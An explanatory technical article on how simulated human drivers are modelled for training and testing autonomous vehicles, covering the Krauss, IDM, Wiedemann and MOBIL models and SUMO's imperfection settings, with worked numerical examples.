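# Modelling human drivers, and their imperfections, in mixed traffic with autonomous vehicles

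## What is a driver model, and what is it for?

A driver model is a rule or program, such as a few lines of code or a neural network, that determines how a simulated human-driven vehicle moves. Companies and researchers who build autonomous vehicles use driver models to fill simulated roads with traffic, so that a vehicle can practise and make mistakes without hurting anyone. For example, an autonomous vehicle on an on-ramp may find that the only gap within reach is just ahead of a simulated car, and that the gap is long enough only if that car's driver eases off. The model's designer has already settled, perhaps without much thought, whether the driver always notices a car coming in from the side. If the driver always notices and eases off, the merge is safe every time, but if the designer lets the driver look away now and then, the same merge sometimes ends in a crash.

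Autonomous vehicles already share roads with human drivers, which engineers call mixed traffic. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It was giving 500,000 paid rides a week by the spring, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October, with a reported plan to grow it fivefold within 14 months. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had a presence in 30 cities and had driven more than 390 million autonomous kilometres by the end of October, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, a Chinese news story on Baidu's quarterly results. Freeways, where merges are fastest, are a partial exception for now. Waymo had opened them to its cars in five of its 13 operating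 areas, but Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported in November that it had stopped using them nationwide after a ban in California.

### How simulated traffic works

Microscopic traffic simulation moves each vehicle separately, whereas older large-scale models treat traffic as a flow, like water in a pipe. Time advances in short steps, often a tenth of a second. At each step, the simulator gives every driver model a description of its vehicle's surroundings, collects an action from each, and then moves all the vehicles accordingly.

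Driver models mainly cover two decisions, how fast to drive and when to change lanes. A car-following model sets a vehicle's speed or acceleration from the gap and the speed difference to the vehicle ahead. The best known is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), an equation published in 2000. The usual lane-changing model, MOBIL, allows a change when the driver's own gain in acceleration outweighs the braking that the change forces on others. In their survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) find that the popular simulators SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA still mostly rely on simple rules like these or on recordings. They say the rules capture overall traffic behaviour but represent the variety of individual drivers poorly.

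In log replay, the simulator moves the background vehicles along paths that real cars once took. This is realistic until the autonomous vehicle does something that the car in the recording did not do. Suppose the original car merged behind a saloon, but the autonomous vehicle merges ahead of it. The saloon continues along its recorded path and drives into the autonomous vehicle. Researchers call this open-loop simulation, meaning that the background drivers' movements do not depend on what the autonomous vehicle does. In closed-loop simulation, each vehicle's actions change what the other drivers see next, so the saloon's driver can brake.

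Researchers also use the terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" for tests of the autonomous vehicle itself. In an open-loop test, the vehicle plans one path from a starting scene, and the tester compares that path with what a human did. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle chooses again at every step and each choice affects the situation it faces next, so small mistakes can accumulate.

A background driver that reacts may still react wrongly. Logs record how people responded to what happened, but not how they would have responded to something else. Rahmani and colleagues treat this as the most basic difficulty for models learned from logs. In their account, the traffic looks realistic while the autonomous vehicle follows its recorded path, but once the vehicle leaves that path, the simulated drivers may fail to brake, or may yield when no person would.

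### Three jobs

The first job of a driver model is to populate the world in which an autonomous vehicle learns. What the vehicle learns is a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In reinforcement learning the policy improves by trial and error. After each step the simulator issues a reward, a number that might be slightly positive for progress and heavily negative for a collision, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

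J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Driver models enter through the expectation sign. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, write the next state of the world as a draw from P(next state | state, robot's action, humans' actions), with the humans' actions themselves drawn from the driver model. Replace the drivers and J becomes a different function, even though the road, the car and the reward stay as they were.

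Some made-up numbers for the merge show how much the driver model can affect what the policy learns. Suppose pushing into the gap earns 3 points for the time saved and a collision loses 1,000. If other drivers always notice and brake, pushing in earns 3 points every time, and reinforcement learning will settle on it. If one driver in 200 fails to notice and a collision results, the average loss from collisions is 5 points, so pushing in averages about −2 and the policy learns to wait.

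The most realistic driver models are not necessarily the best ones for training a driving policy. Jiang and colleagues trained policies for highway driving, and for a robot that takes an object from a person's hand, against a range of rule-based and learned models of people. How closely a model resembled human data did not consistently predict how well the resulting policy performed. Training against a different distribution of behaviour from the one used in the test sometimes gave a better policy than training against the test distribution itself. The highway experiments ran in a small, fast simulator in which the vehicle chose among a few discrete actions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an industrial system, but the distinction between realism and usefulness probably does.

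The second job is testing, and here realism matters a great deal more. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose a scheme in which an independent tester treats the autonomous vehicle as a black box, puts it among simulated background vehicles and measures how often crashes occur. They write a single test drive as

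x = [s(0), u(0), u(1), …, u(k)],

where s(0) holds the starting positions and speeds of all the vehicles and each u holds what the background drivers do at one step. The crash rate is the average of P(crash | x) over drives, with x drawn from the distribution of ordinary traffic. Everything in x after the first term comes out of the driver model. If the simulated drivers are more alert than real ones, the autonomous vehicle will look safer than it is, and no amount of extra simulated mileage will correct the figure.

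In one example, a background vehicle cuts in aggressively. The tester wants to know whether the autonomous vehicle brakes or swerves in time, and whether its hard braking causes the car behind to run into it. Whether that second crash happens depends as much on the simulated driver behind as on the vehicle under test. Serious crashes are also rare. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in its cities is 0.21 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, or about one per five million miles, and Liu and colleagues estimate that a meaningful evaluation by mileage alone would take billions of miles. A driver model for testing therefore has to accurately reproduce behaviour that a typical simulated driver will hardly ever show.

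The third use of a driver model is prediction, which happens on board the vehicle in real traffic. An autonomous vehicle cannot observe what other drivers intend, so its planner (the part that chooses a path) relies on a model that forecasts where each of them will go. The forecast is a distribution P(Y | X, C) over future paths Y, given the observed motion X and the context C, such as the lane layout. It has to be a distribution because a car approaching a junction may turn left, turn right or go straight on, and the average of those three paths would run onto the pavement.

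Merging is harder because the planner must forecast how the other driver will respond to its own move. One approach in the survey by Rahmani and colleagues uses game theory. The autonomous vehicle acts as leader, chooses its action on the assumption that other drivers will respond in their own best interest, and may nudge forward to claim the right of way. This works if the other driver is paying attention. The survey's main reservation about the game-theoretic approach is that assuming rational drivers, even imperfectly rational ones, may leave out distraction, confusion and rule-breaking.

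These jobs can share the same models. A prediction model that a simulator queries at every step is in effect a driver model, and could control the other vehicles in a training simulation. But its training only scored its forecasts against recordings, and never required it to recover from its own mistakes. Once it is driving, small errors carry it into situations that its training data did not contain.

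### Difference, variation and error

Designers who want simulated drivers to be imperfect can mean heterogeneity, random variation or error. Heterogeneity is a lasting difference between drivers. For example, one commuter likes to drive at 110 km/h with a two-second gap, another prefers 130 km/h and half a second, and both will want the same next month. Random variation occurs within one driver, as when the first commuter's speed wanders between 107 and 113 km/h on an empty, straight road for no reason that she could give. If she reads a message for two seconds and misses the brake lights ahead, that is an error, and it can cause a crash.

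These need different mathematics. Write a driver's acceleration as

a(t) = f(x(t); θ) + ε(t),

where x(t) is what the driver perceives at time t, θ stands for her preferences and ε(t) is noise. Heterogeneity is a probability distribution over θ: the simulator draws a value once for each driver and keeps it for the whole drive. Random variation lives in ε, which the simulator draws again and again as the drive goes on. Inattention changes x. While the lapse lasts, the driver acts on the scene as it was when she looked away, and the modeller has to specify how often lapses begin and how long they last.

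Increasing one kind of driver imperfection in a model does not reproduce the effects of another. For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when the leader brakes at 4 m/s². A follower who looks away for the first two seconds of braking ends up 8 metres closer and closing at 8 metres per second. If the follower is instead attentive but noisy, with random accelerations of typically 0.2 m/s² drawn independently every tenth of a second, the noise shifts the car's speed by about 0.09 metres per second over the same two seconds. Ten times as much noise would still shift it by less than 1 metre per second, and would make the car jerk in a way that no human drives.

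The danger of a lapse depends on how closely the driver is following, which varies between drivers. With a two-second gap, the inattentive follower still has 52 metres left when she looks up, which is plenty. With a half-second gap she has 7 metres, and would need 8 even with emergency braking at 8 m/s². A tailgater who watches the road can usually match the leader's braking, and a distracted driver who keeps a long gap usually has room to stop, so crashes come mainly from short gaps and lapses together. A simulation that includes only one of the two will therefore miss many of these collisions.

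Waymo's crash figures suggest that this has some practical importance. Of the injury crashes the company classifies by type, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, far more than any other kind. That is 48% below the human benchmark, while crashes at intersections are 96% below it. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 can include crashes where a person drove into the back of a robotaxi. An autonomous vehicle has limited ability to prevent those, and they would rarely occur in a simulation where the drivers behind always notice the vehicle ahead.

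### Three families of model

Rule-based models, such as the IDM and the Krauss model, compute a driver's action from hand-written equations with a few adjustable parameters. In SUMO's Krauss model, "driver imperfection" is a single parameter. Cognitive models represent the processes behind the action, such as perception, attention and judgement of risk. For example, *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025) builds driving style from personality, physiology and attention, which bias what the simulated driver perceives and decides. Machine-learned models learn to drive by imitating recorded drivers or by reinforcement learning, including self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the vehicles.

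Rahmani and colleagues claim that purely data-driven agents cannot predict human errors such as inattention, misjudgement and overload. They add that these models often produce varied behaviour by sampling arbitrary internal variables, whereas a cognitive model would vary something meaningful, such as reaction time or risk tolerance. "Cannot" may be too strong, since a network could in principle reproduce lapses if its training recordings contained enough of them, but recordings of ordinary driving contain few. A designer who wants a simulated driver to look away one time in 200 can write that directly into a cognitive model or add it to a rule-based one as an extra. A model learned from logs may have no setting for it.

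## How do rule-based models represent different drivers?

In a rule-based model, every simulated driver follows the same equation, and drivers differ only in their parameter values. A tailgater and a cautious driver may differ by less than a second in a single parameter, such as the time gap they try to keep from the car ahead. The kinds of driver a simulation can represent therefore depend on which parameters its equations have and what values the designer gives them.

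### The Krauss model: as fast as is safe

In the late 1990s, Stefan Krauß published the model that SUMO now uses by default. In *Breakdown and recovery in traffic flow models*, Nagel, Kayatz and Wagner summarise its basic idea as drivers going as fast as they can without crashing.

"Safe" has an exact meaning here. Suppose the car in front, travelling at speed V, brakes to a standstill without warning. If it brakes at a rate b, it covers V²/(2b) before it stops. The follower, at speed v, covers a distance vτ before braking begins, where τ is a reaction time, and then needs another v²/(2b). With a gap s between the bumpers, the follower stops in time if

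v²/(2b) + vτ ≤ V²/(2b) + s.

At 25 m/s (90 km/h) and SUMO's default braking rate of 4.5 m/s², each car needs 69 m to stop. When both cars travel at the same speed, their braking distances cancel, so a follower with a one-second reaction time needs a gap of only 25 m.

The safe speed is the largest v that satisfies the condition. Finding it exactly takes a square root, which was slow on the computers of the time, and Krauß used a shortcut. Since v² − V² = (v − V)(v + V), the condition rearranges to

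v_safe = V + (s − Vτ) / ((v + V)/(2b) + τ),

with the follower's current speed standing in for v on the right-hand side. The safe speed is the leader's speed plus a correction. If the gap is longer than Vτ the follower may go faster than the leader, and if it is shorter the follower must go slower. The denominator is the time needed to brake from the average of the two speeds, plus the reaction time. In the example it comes to 6.6 seconds, so a gap of 15 m, which is 10 m too short, gives a safe speed of about 23.5 m/s. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, compared the shortcut with the exact solution for a follower at 30 m/s and found an average difference of 0.05 m/s.

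At each time step of length Δt the driver then takes the lowest of three speeds:

v_new = min{v + aΔt, v_safe, v_max}.

Here a is the driver's maximum acceleration and v_max is the desired speed. The car moves forward by v_new × Δt, and the calculation repeats. SUMO also subtracts a random amount from the speed, set by the parameter sigma. Current versions of SUMO solve the same braking condition in a form adapted to discrete time steps.

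Krauß proved that cars obeying his rule never collide, but Erdmann and Wagner note that this requires a time step no longer than τ, a safe starting state, and a follower that brakes no harder than the leader. If the leader brakes at 3 m/s² and the follower plans to brake at 6, the follower can start braking so late that it hits the leader while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the leader's. The problem arises as soon as a designer gives drivers different braking rates. SUMO avoids it by having the follower assume that the leader brakes at least as hard as the follower can.

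### The Intelligent Driver Model

The IDM gives an acceleration directly. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, wrote it as

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v0)⁴ − (s*/s)²],

where v is the driver's speed and s the gap to the car ahead.

On an empty road s is very large, so the last term vanishes and leaves the free-road term a[1 − (v/v0)⁴], which brings the driver up to the desired speed v0. With a = 1.4 m/s², the car accelerates at 1.4 m/s² from rest, 1.3 m/s² at half the desired speed and 0.5 m/s² at nine-tenths of it. The fourth power is a modelling choice. With a power of 1, acceleration would fall steadily from the start, and with a very high power it would stay constant until the driver reached v0. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing judged a value in between to be the most realistic.

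The interaction term, −a(s*/s)², slows the driver down as the gap closes. It compares the actual gap s with a desired gap

s* = s0 + vT + v·Δv/(2√(ab)).

The standstill gap s0 is the space the driver leaves in a stationary queue. T is the time gap, in seconds, that the driver wants to keep while moving, and Δv is the speed at which the driver is closing on the car ahead. a is again the maximum acceleration, and b is the deceleration the driver finds comfortable.

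The last part of s* produces the braking that gave the model its name. When a driver approaches a stationary car, Δv equals v, and if s0 and vT are ignored, the interaction term becomes v⁴/(4bs²), or (v²/2s)²/b. Here v²/2s is the required rate, the constant braking rate that would stop the driver just in time. The IDM driver therefore brakes at the square of the required rate, divided by b. At 25 m/s and 200 m from the obstacle, the required rate is 1.6 m/s², and a driver with b = 2 m/s² brakes at 1.2 m/s², a little less than necessary. At 100 m, the required rate is 3.1 m/s² and the driver brakes at 4.9 m/s², harder than necessary, until the situation is under control. In both cases the braking settles towards b.

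### The gap a driver leaves

When a line of cars travels at a steady speed, nobody is accelerating and Δv is zero. Setting the IDM equation to zero and solving for s gives the equilibrium gap:

s_e = (s0 + vT) / √(1 − (v/v0)⁴).

Two drivers are travelling at 25 m/s, want to travel at 33.3 m/s (120 km/h), and leave 2 m to the car in front when stopped. One has T = 1.0 s and the other T = 1.8 s. The square root is 0.83 for both, so the first driver leaves (2 + 25)/0.83, about 33 m, and the second leaves (2 + 45)/0.83, about 57 m. These are time gaps of 1.3 and 2.3 seconds, both longer than T, because drivers close to their desired speed accelerate less and fall back a little. Setting T to a time gap measured on a road therefore makes simulated drivers follow at a greater distance than the real ones did.

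Suppose an autonomous vehicle 5 m long joins the motorway at 25 m/s and aims for the middle of one of these gaps. In the 57 m gap, it has 26 m in front and 26 m behind, about a second each way, so it can match speed and move across. In the 33 m gap, it has just under 14 m in front and behind, or about half a second each way. The sensible choice is then to stay on the ramp and adjust its speed for another gap, unless it relies on the driver behind to make room.

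The IDM driver behind will make room, since the model reacts to whatever gap appears. With a = 1.4 m/s², the driver with the short time gap brakes at about 4.4 m/s² when the vehicle appears 14 m ahead. The driver with the long time gap brakes at about 3.6 m/s², even when the vehicle appears 26 m ahead. The second figure looks too high, as few people brake that hard when a car moves in one second ahead of them at their own speed. IDM braking depends on the ratio of the desired gap to the actual one, so a driver who wants a long gap brakes hard when it shrinks. SUMO's developers warn in the manual page *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes* that the IDM's default parameters make drivers very conservative about the gaps they accept when changing lanes.

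### Drivers who react only to what they notice

Simulated drivers in the Krauss and IDM models adjust their speed at every time step, whereas a person following another car mostly does nothing until the gap or the closing speed has changed enough to notice. In 1974, Rainer Wiedemann in Karlsruhe built a model around these perception thresholds, and PTV Group's commercial simulator Vissim uses versions of it today.

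A driver judges closing speed mainly from how fast the car ahead appears to grow. A car of width w at distance d fills an angle of about w/d, which grows at a rate of w·Δv/d² when the closing speed is Δv. If drivers notice this growth only above a certain rate, the smallest noticeable Δv rises with the square of the distance. A driver who can just notice a closing speed of 1 m/s at 30 m will need 4 m/s at 60 m. The source code for SUMO's version of Wiedemann's model subtracts the standstill distance from the distance and computes the threshold from the square of the result.

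The thresholds divide driving into four states, each with its own acceleration formula. In free driving, no car ahead is close enough to matter, and the driver holds the desired speed. In the approaching state, the driver notices that the car ahead is slower and brakes to match its speed. In the following state, the speed difference is too small to notice. PTV Group's *Driving states in the traffic flow model according to Wiedemann* explains that the driver then neither brakes nor accelerates consciously, so the gap drifts. In the braking state, the gap has fallen below the driver's minimum safe distance, and the driver brakes hard.

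Wiedemann wrote differences between people into the thresholds themselves. In the equations as Durrani sets them out in an online guide, the minimum following distance is

AX + (BXadd + BXmult × RND1(i)) × √V,

where AX is the standstill distance, V is speed and RND1(i) is a random number belonging to driver i. One driver starts to brake at a distance that another finds comfortable, and keeps that habit.

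A later version, Wiedemann 99, has a simpler distance rule, and modellers prefer it for motorways. Its main parameter, spacing time, works much like the IDM's T. SUMO's default is 1.3 seconds. *Self-Regulating Cars* (2025), a study of automated traffic control, used Vissim with spacing times of 2 to 3 seconds, chosen to match observed car-following. At 25 m/s, SUMO's default gives a spacing of about 33 m and the study's range gives 50 to 75 m, so a merging vehicle would meet quite different traffic in the two simulations, although both use the same model.

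### Changing lanes with more or less politeness

The lane-changing rule MOBIL ("minimising overall braking induced by lane changes") uses the car-following model to calculate how hard each nearby driver would accelerate or brake before and after a lane change. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, describe two tests. The safety test forbids the change if the new follower, the driver who would end up behind in the target lane, would have to brake harder than about 4 m/s². In the merge above, this limit rules out the 33 m gap, where the follower would brake at 4.4 m/s², and allows the 57 m gap.

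The incentive test decides whether the change is worth making. The driver changes lanes if

own gain + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold.

Each gain is the acceleration after the lane change minus the acceleration before it, so a follower who has to brake has a negative gain. The old follower is the driver now behind. The threshold, often 0.2 m/s², prevents lane changes for trivial advantages, and the politeness factor p weights the followers' gains. Suppose a driver stuck behind a lorry would gain 0.9 m/s² by pulling out, the new follower would lose 1.5, and the old follower would gain 0.3. An egoist with p = 0 pulls out because 0.9 exceeds the threshold. At p = 0.5 the total is 0.3, so the driver still pulls out. At p = 1 it is −0.3, so the driver stays behind the lorry.

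A slow driver with a high politeness factor p also counts the benefit to a faster car behind and may move over to let it pass. In this way, according to *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL*, a "pushy" driver can induce a slower one to clear the lane.

MOBIL's safety test assumes that a driver changing lanes can predict exactly how hard the driver behind will brake, which no human can do. Kesting and colleagues note that, under this assumption, lane changes never cause a crash as long as the car-following model is itself crash-free. An autonomous vehicle simulated among MOBIL drivers may therefore encounter impolite drivers, but not drivers who misjudge a gap.

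### Building a varied population

The simplest way to build a mixed population is to define a few types of driver. Kesting and colleagues proposed the values below for the IDM. The bottom row is calculated from the equilibrium formula.

| | Normal | Timid | Aggressive | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v0 (km/h) | 120 | 100 | 140 | 85 |
| Time gap T (s) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Standstill gap s0 (m) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
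| Maximum acceleration a (m/s²) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Comfortable braking b (m/s²) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Equilibrium gap at 25 m/s (m) | 48 | 84 | 29 | drives more slowly |

At 25 m/s, the timid driver's gap is almost three times the aggressive driver's, although their time gaps differ by less than a factor of two. Most of the extra distance comes from desired speed, because 25 m/s is already nine-tenths of the timid driver's desired speed.

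Kesting and colleagues suggest varying each driver's parameters at random around the values for the type, for instance evenly within 20%, so that drivers of the same type are not identical. A normal driver's T would then fall between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds.

A driver's behaviour can also change gradually. People tend to leave longer time gaps after a while in a jam, and Kesting and colleagues model this by letting the time gap T grow to as much as 1.8 times its normal value, with an adjustment time of about five minutes. A normal driver stuck at a standstill for long enough ends up with T = 2.7 s. This change depends on the driver's recent experience, so it is neither a lasting difference between drivers nor random noise.

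By default, SUMO varies only the desired speed between cars. It multiplies the speed limit by a factor drawn for each car from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, so about 95% of cars have a desired speed between 80% and 120% of the limit. For trucks the standard deviation is 0.05. Before version 1.0.0 the default deviation was zero, as SUMO's *VehicleSpeed* page records, so every car on an open road had the same desired speed and the gaps between cars hardly changed.

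The other settings default to the same values for every ordinary passenger car: τ is 1 second, the standstill gap 2.5 m, the maximum acceleration 2.6 m/s² and the braking rate 4.5 m/s². Drivers' eagerness to change lanes and willingness to cooperate are also constant. This matters most in dense traffic. When the car ahead is slower than a driver would like, the desired speed no longer affects the Krauss formula's result, and every car settles at the same distance, which is 27.5 m at 25 m/s if random slowing is left out. SUMO's defaults therefore produce varied drivers on an empty road but identical ones in a queue, so an autonomous vehicle merging into that queue will never meet a tailgater.

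SUMO makes it easy to give each car its own parameters, and Erdmann and Wagner write in a footnote that they have had to review papers claiming this as their main innovation. They also point out that some researchers call the result a stochastic model, which is misleading because, once the simulator has drawn each driver's parameters, the drivers behave deterministically if random slowing is switched off.

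Drawing several parameters at once is harder. SUMO includes a tool that varies them independently, but real habits probably go together, as they do in the table, where the aggressive driver is faster, follows more closely, and accelerates and brakes harder. If each of the five parameters can take either the timid or the aggressive value, there are 32 possible drivers. Two of them are the types in the table. The other 30 are mixtures, such as someone who wants to drive at 140 km/h, accelerates more gently than anyone but a truck driver, and then brakes late and hard. Some mixtures must exist, since it is easy to imagine a fast driver who keeps a long distance, but others probably don't match any real driver.

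Drawing each parameter independently also produces too few of the drivers who matter most for safety. Suppose that 10% of drivers follow very closely, and that the same 10% drive far above the limit. With independent draws, only 1% of simulated drivers do both. Each parameter still matches its real distribution, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the error. One remedy is to define complete driver types and draw from those, giving each type a probability, which SUMO also supports. Only measurements of real drivers can show how strongly the parameters are correlated.

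### Why these drivers resemble cruise control

Whatever their parameters, drivers simulated with car-following equations like the IDM react instantly, know the gap and the speed difference exactly, and respond only to the car directly in front. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing list these assumptions in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*, the paper that introduced the Human Driver Model (HDM). They observe that such models describe something close to adaptive cruise control, the system in many cars that keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead.

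The IDM resembles adaptive cruise control because it uses the same inputs in the same way. Adaptive cruise control measures the gap and the speed difference with a sensor, reads the car's own speed, and computes an acceleration almost without delay. In *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics*, Kesting, Treiber and colleagues suggest that car-following models describe these systems more accurately than they describe people. The Krauss model includes a reaction time in its safety condition, which makes simulated drivers keep a longer gap, but they never react late because they recalculate at every step from exact, current information. Drivers in Wiedemann's model are more like people because they ignore differences too small to see.

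Real drivers are worse than cruise control in some respects and better in others. On German motorways the most common time gap in dense traffic is about 0.9 to 1 second, roughly as long as a typical reaction time, and some people drive at 0.3 seconds. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing conclude that people must be looking several cars ahead and anticipating, since someone who watched only the car in front could not follow that closely safely. When they added these abilities to the IDM together with delays and misjudgements, the effects largely cancelled out, and the simulated jams behaved much as they did under the original IDM. This result is a good reason to use the original IDM for studying congestion, but a much weaker reason to use it for studying how one driver responds to one bad merge, where a delay may decide the outcome before anticipation can help.

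Suppose an autonomous vehicle pulls out at 15 m/s, 5 m ahead of a car doing 25 m/s. To avoid a collision, the driver behind must immediately brake at 10 m/s², which is more than most tyres can deliver on a dry road. Without braking, the cars collide after half a second, before most people would have reached the pedal. An IDM driver with the "normal" parameters avoids the crash by braking at more than 700 m/s². Ivanchev, Braud and colleagues (2019), in *On the Need for Novel Tools and Models for Mixed Traffic Analysis*, criticise collision-free models, including the IDM, the Krauss model and MOBIL, for producing such impossible braking in critical situations. A simulator can cap the braking, as SUMO does at 9 m/s² by default. The crash then happens, but the simulated driver still starts braking the moment the vehicle appears.

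## What do "driver imperfection" settings actually do?

SUMO has a setting called sigma, which its documentation calls "the driver imperfection". It ranges from 0, for perfect driving, to 1, with a default of 0.5. In the default Krauss model, sigma only makes drivers go more slowly than they could. Despite the name, raising it makes them safer to share a road with, if anything.

### Random slowing

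At each time step, SUMO takes the speed that the Krauss model has chosen, v_new, and lowers it by a random amount:

v = v_new − σ·a·Δt·ξ.

Here σ is sigma, a is the driver's maximum acceleration, Δt is the length of the step, and ξ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn for each driver at every step. With SUMO's defaults (σ = 0.5 and a = 2.6 m/s²), drivers end a one-second step 0 to 1.3 m/s slower than they otherwise would, and 0.65 m/s slower on average. Below 2.6 m/s, the code in SUMO's *MSCFModel_Krauss.cpp* scales the reduction to the driver's speed instead, so that a stopped driver can always start moving.

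SUMO subtracts the sigma term after it calculates the safe speed, so the result is never above the safe speed. A driver with a sigma of 1 still notices a braking car at once and stops in time. Erdmann and Wagner do not include sigma in their list of features that can cause rear-end collisions in SUMO's default model. The features they list are a reaction time τ shorter than the time step, an understated braking rate for the car ahead, and simulated perception errors.

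Sigma also lengthens the gaps between cars. To keep up with a leader at 25 m/s while losing 0.65 m/s at every step, a driver needs a safe speed of 25.65 m/s, which under the Krauss formula requires a gap of about 29 m instead of 25 m. An autonomous vehicle trying to merge behind the leader therefore has about 4 m more room than it would among "perfect" drivers, and about 8 m more at a sigma of 1.

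Sigma does produce jams. If one driver slows by 1 m/s for no reason, the driver behind has to slow too, and then slows by a further random amount of her own. In dense traffic, the slowing can grow from car to car until somebody stops, and a stop-and-go wave travels back along the road although nothing is blocking it. On an empty road, sigma only makes the car's speed uneven. The SUMO developer Jakob Erdmann (2021) calls the resulting speed curve "ragged" in *Using random seed*, a reply on the simulator's mailing list. Sigma adds random variation within each driver. For lasting differences between drivers, SUMO's documentation recommends using a spread of desired speeds instead.

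### The same sigma at a different time step

SUMO's default time step is one second, but researchers who simulate autonomous vehicles often use a tenth of a second. The shorter step changes the simulated drivers' behaviour a great deal, even though the formula multiplies the reduction by Δt.

With a one-second step, an accelerating driver loses between 0 and 1.3 m/s in one random draw, with a standard deviation of 0.38 m/s. With steps of a tenth of a second, the driver loses between 0 and 0.13 m/s in each of ten draws over the same second. The average total loss is still 0.65 m/s, but the standard deviation falls to 0.12 m/s because high and low draws partly cancel.

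Shortening the time step has a larger effect on a driver who has reached her desired speed. In a tenth of a second she can lose at most 0.13 m/s and regain up to 0.26 m/s, so she recovers each loss before the next draw. Her speed is on average only 0.065 m/s below the speed she wants, compared with 0.65 m/s in the one-second simulation. The extra following distance also shrinks, from about 4 m to less than half a metre. A researcher who shortens the time step to train an autonomous vehicle therefore removes most of the drivers' imperfection without changing sigma.

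A second setting, sigmaStep, fixes this by controlling how often a driver draws a new random number. A value of 1 means once a second, whatever the time step. SUMO converts each draw into an acceleration and holds it until the next draw. A driver at her desired speed then ends each second up to 1.3 m/s below it, as in the one-second simulation, but reaches that lower speed gradually. The safety calculation still runs at every step and overrides the held acceleration if necessary.

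By default, sigmaStep equals the time step, so a researcher who wants a different value has to set it. If a paper reports sigma but not sigmaStep and the time step, readers can't tell how its simulated drivers behaved.

### IDM drivers ignore sigma

According to SUMO's current documentation, sigma applies only to the Krauss model, its original version, and a model by Peter Wagner, not to the IDM. SUMO's IDM code, in *MSCFModel_IDM.cpp*, never reads sigma and computes each new speed without random numbers.

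It is easy to miss that sigma has no effect on IDM cars in SUMO, because the general table of vehicle settings includes sigma, with a default of 0.5, and SUMO lets users set it on an IDM car. In February 2020, a user who had done so in a simulation of city traffic wrote to the mailing list because the cars seemed to behave deterministically. In *Is imperfection (sigma) supported by IDM?*, Jakob Erdmann (2020) confirmed that they did. The user pointed out that the documentation at the time described sigma as working with the IDM, so researchers from that period may have made the same mistake in good faith.

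A study that reports IDM drivers with a sigma of 0.5 therefore has background drivers with no random variation. They differ in desired speed, but each one always responds to the same situation in the same way. A policy trained among them can learn exactly how short a gap each driver will tolerate, which it could not do with real drivers. Jakob Erdmann (2021), in *Human reaction time in the IDM car-following model*, suggested two options to a user who wanted IDM drivers with human reaction times: the driver state device, with an awareness of 0.5, or SUMO's extended version of the IDM, the EIDM.

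### The driver state device

In SUMO, a "device" is an optional module attached to a simulated vehicle. The driver state device distorts the gap and speed difference that go into the Krauss or IDM equation, but doesn't change the equation. The driver responds correctly to a scene she has slightly misjudged, so she can drive faster than is safe, which cannot happen with sigma.

Lücken, Mintsis and colleagues (2019), in *From Automated to Manual*, built the device to represent people whose attention returns to the road gradually as they take back control from an automated car. Its main setting, awareness, runs from 0.1 to 1. The default value of 1 produces no errors, so attaching the device changes nothing until the researcher lowers awareness. The device has no rule for when a driver's attention drops. The researcher has to supply one or use SUMO's separate module for handing control back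 to a driver.

The errors come from a single number, H, which drifts around zero. In SUMO's *MSDriverState.cpp*, each step updates it by

H(t + Δt) = e^(−Δt/θ)·H(t) + q·√(2Δt/θ)·η,

where η is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The first term pulls H back towards zero and the second pushes it away at random. Mathematicians call this an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The time θ is 100 seconds multiplied by the awareness, and the strength q is 0.2 multiplied by (1 − awareness). With an awareness of 0.5, H is typically about 0.1 in size and takes about 50 seconds to fade.

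SUMO then calculates what the driver perceives:

perceived gap = gap + 0.75 × gap × H
perceived speed difference = speed difference + 0.15 × gap × H.

When the gap is 40 m and H is 0.1, the driver perceives a gap of 43 m and believes that the car ahead is going 0.6 m/s faster than it is. The two errors reinforce each other because a driver who overestimates the gap also overestimates the leader's speed, as Jakob Erdmann (2021) explained to another user. By the formula in the previous section, a Krauss driver who should follow at 25 m when travelling at 25 m/s settles at under 22 m if H stays at 0.1, and at about 30 m if it stays at −0.1.

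H has no upper limit. When Erdmann sampled the process a million times, about 90% of the values fell within 0.2 of zero and the largest were around 0.85. At a gap of 40 m, a value of 0.2 corresponds to a misreading of 6 m, and 0.85 to a misreading of 25 m.

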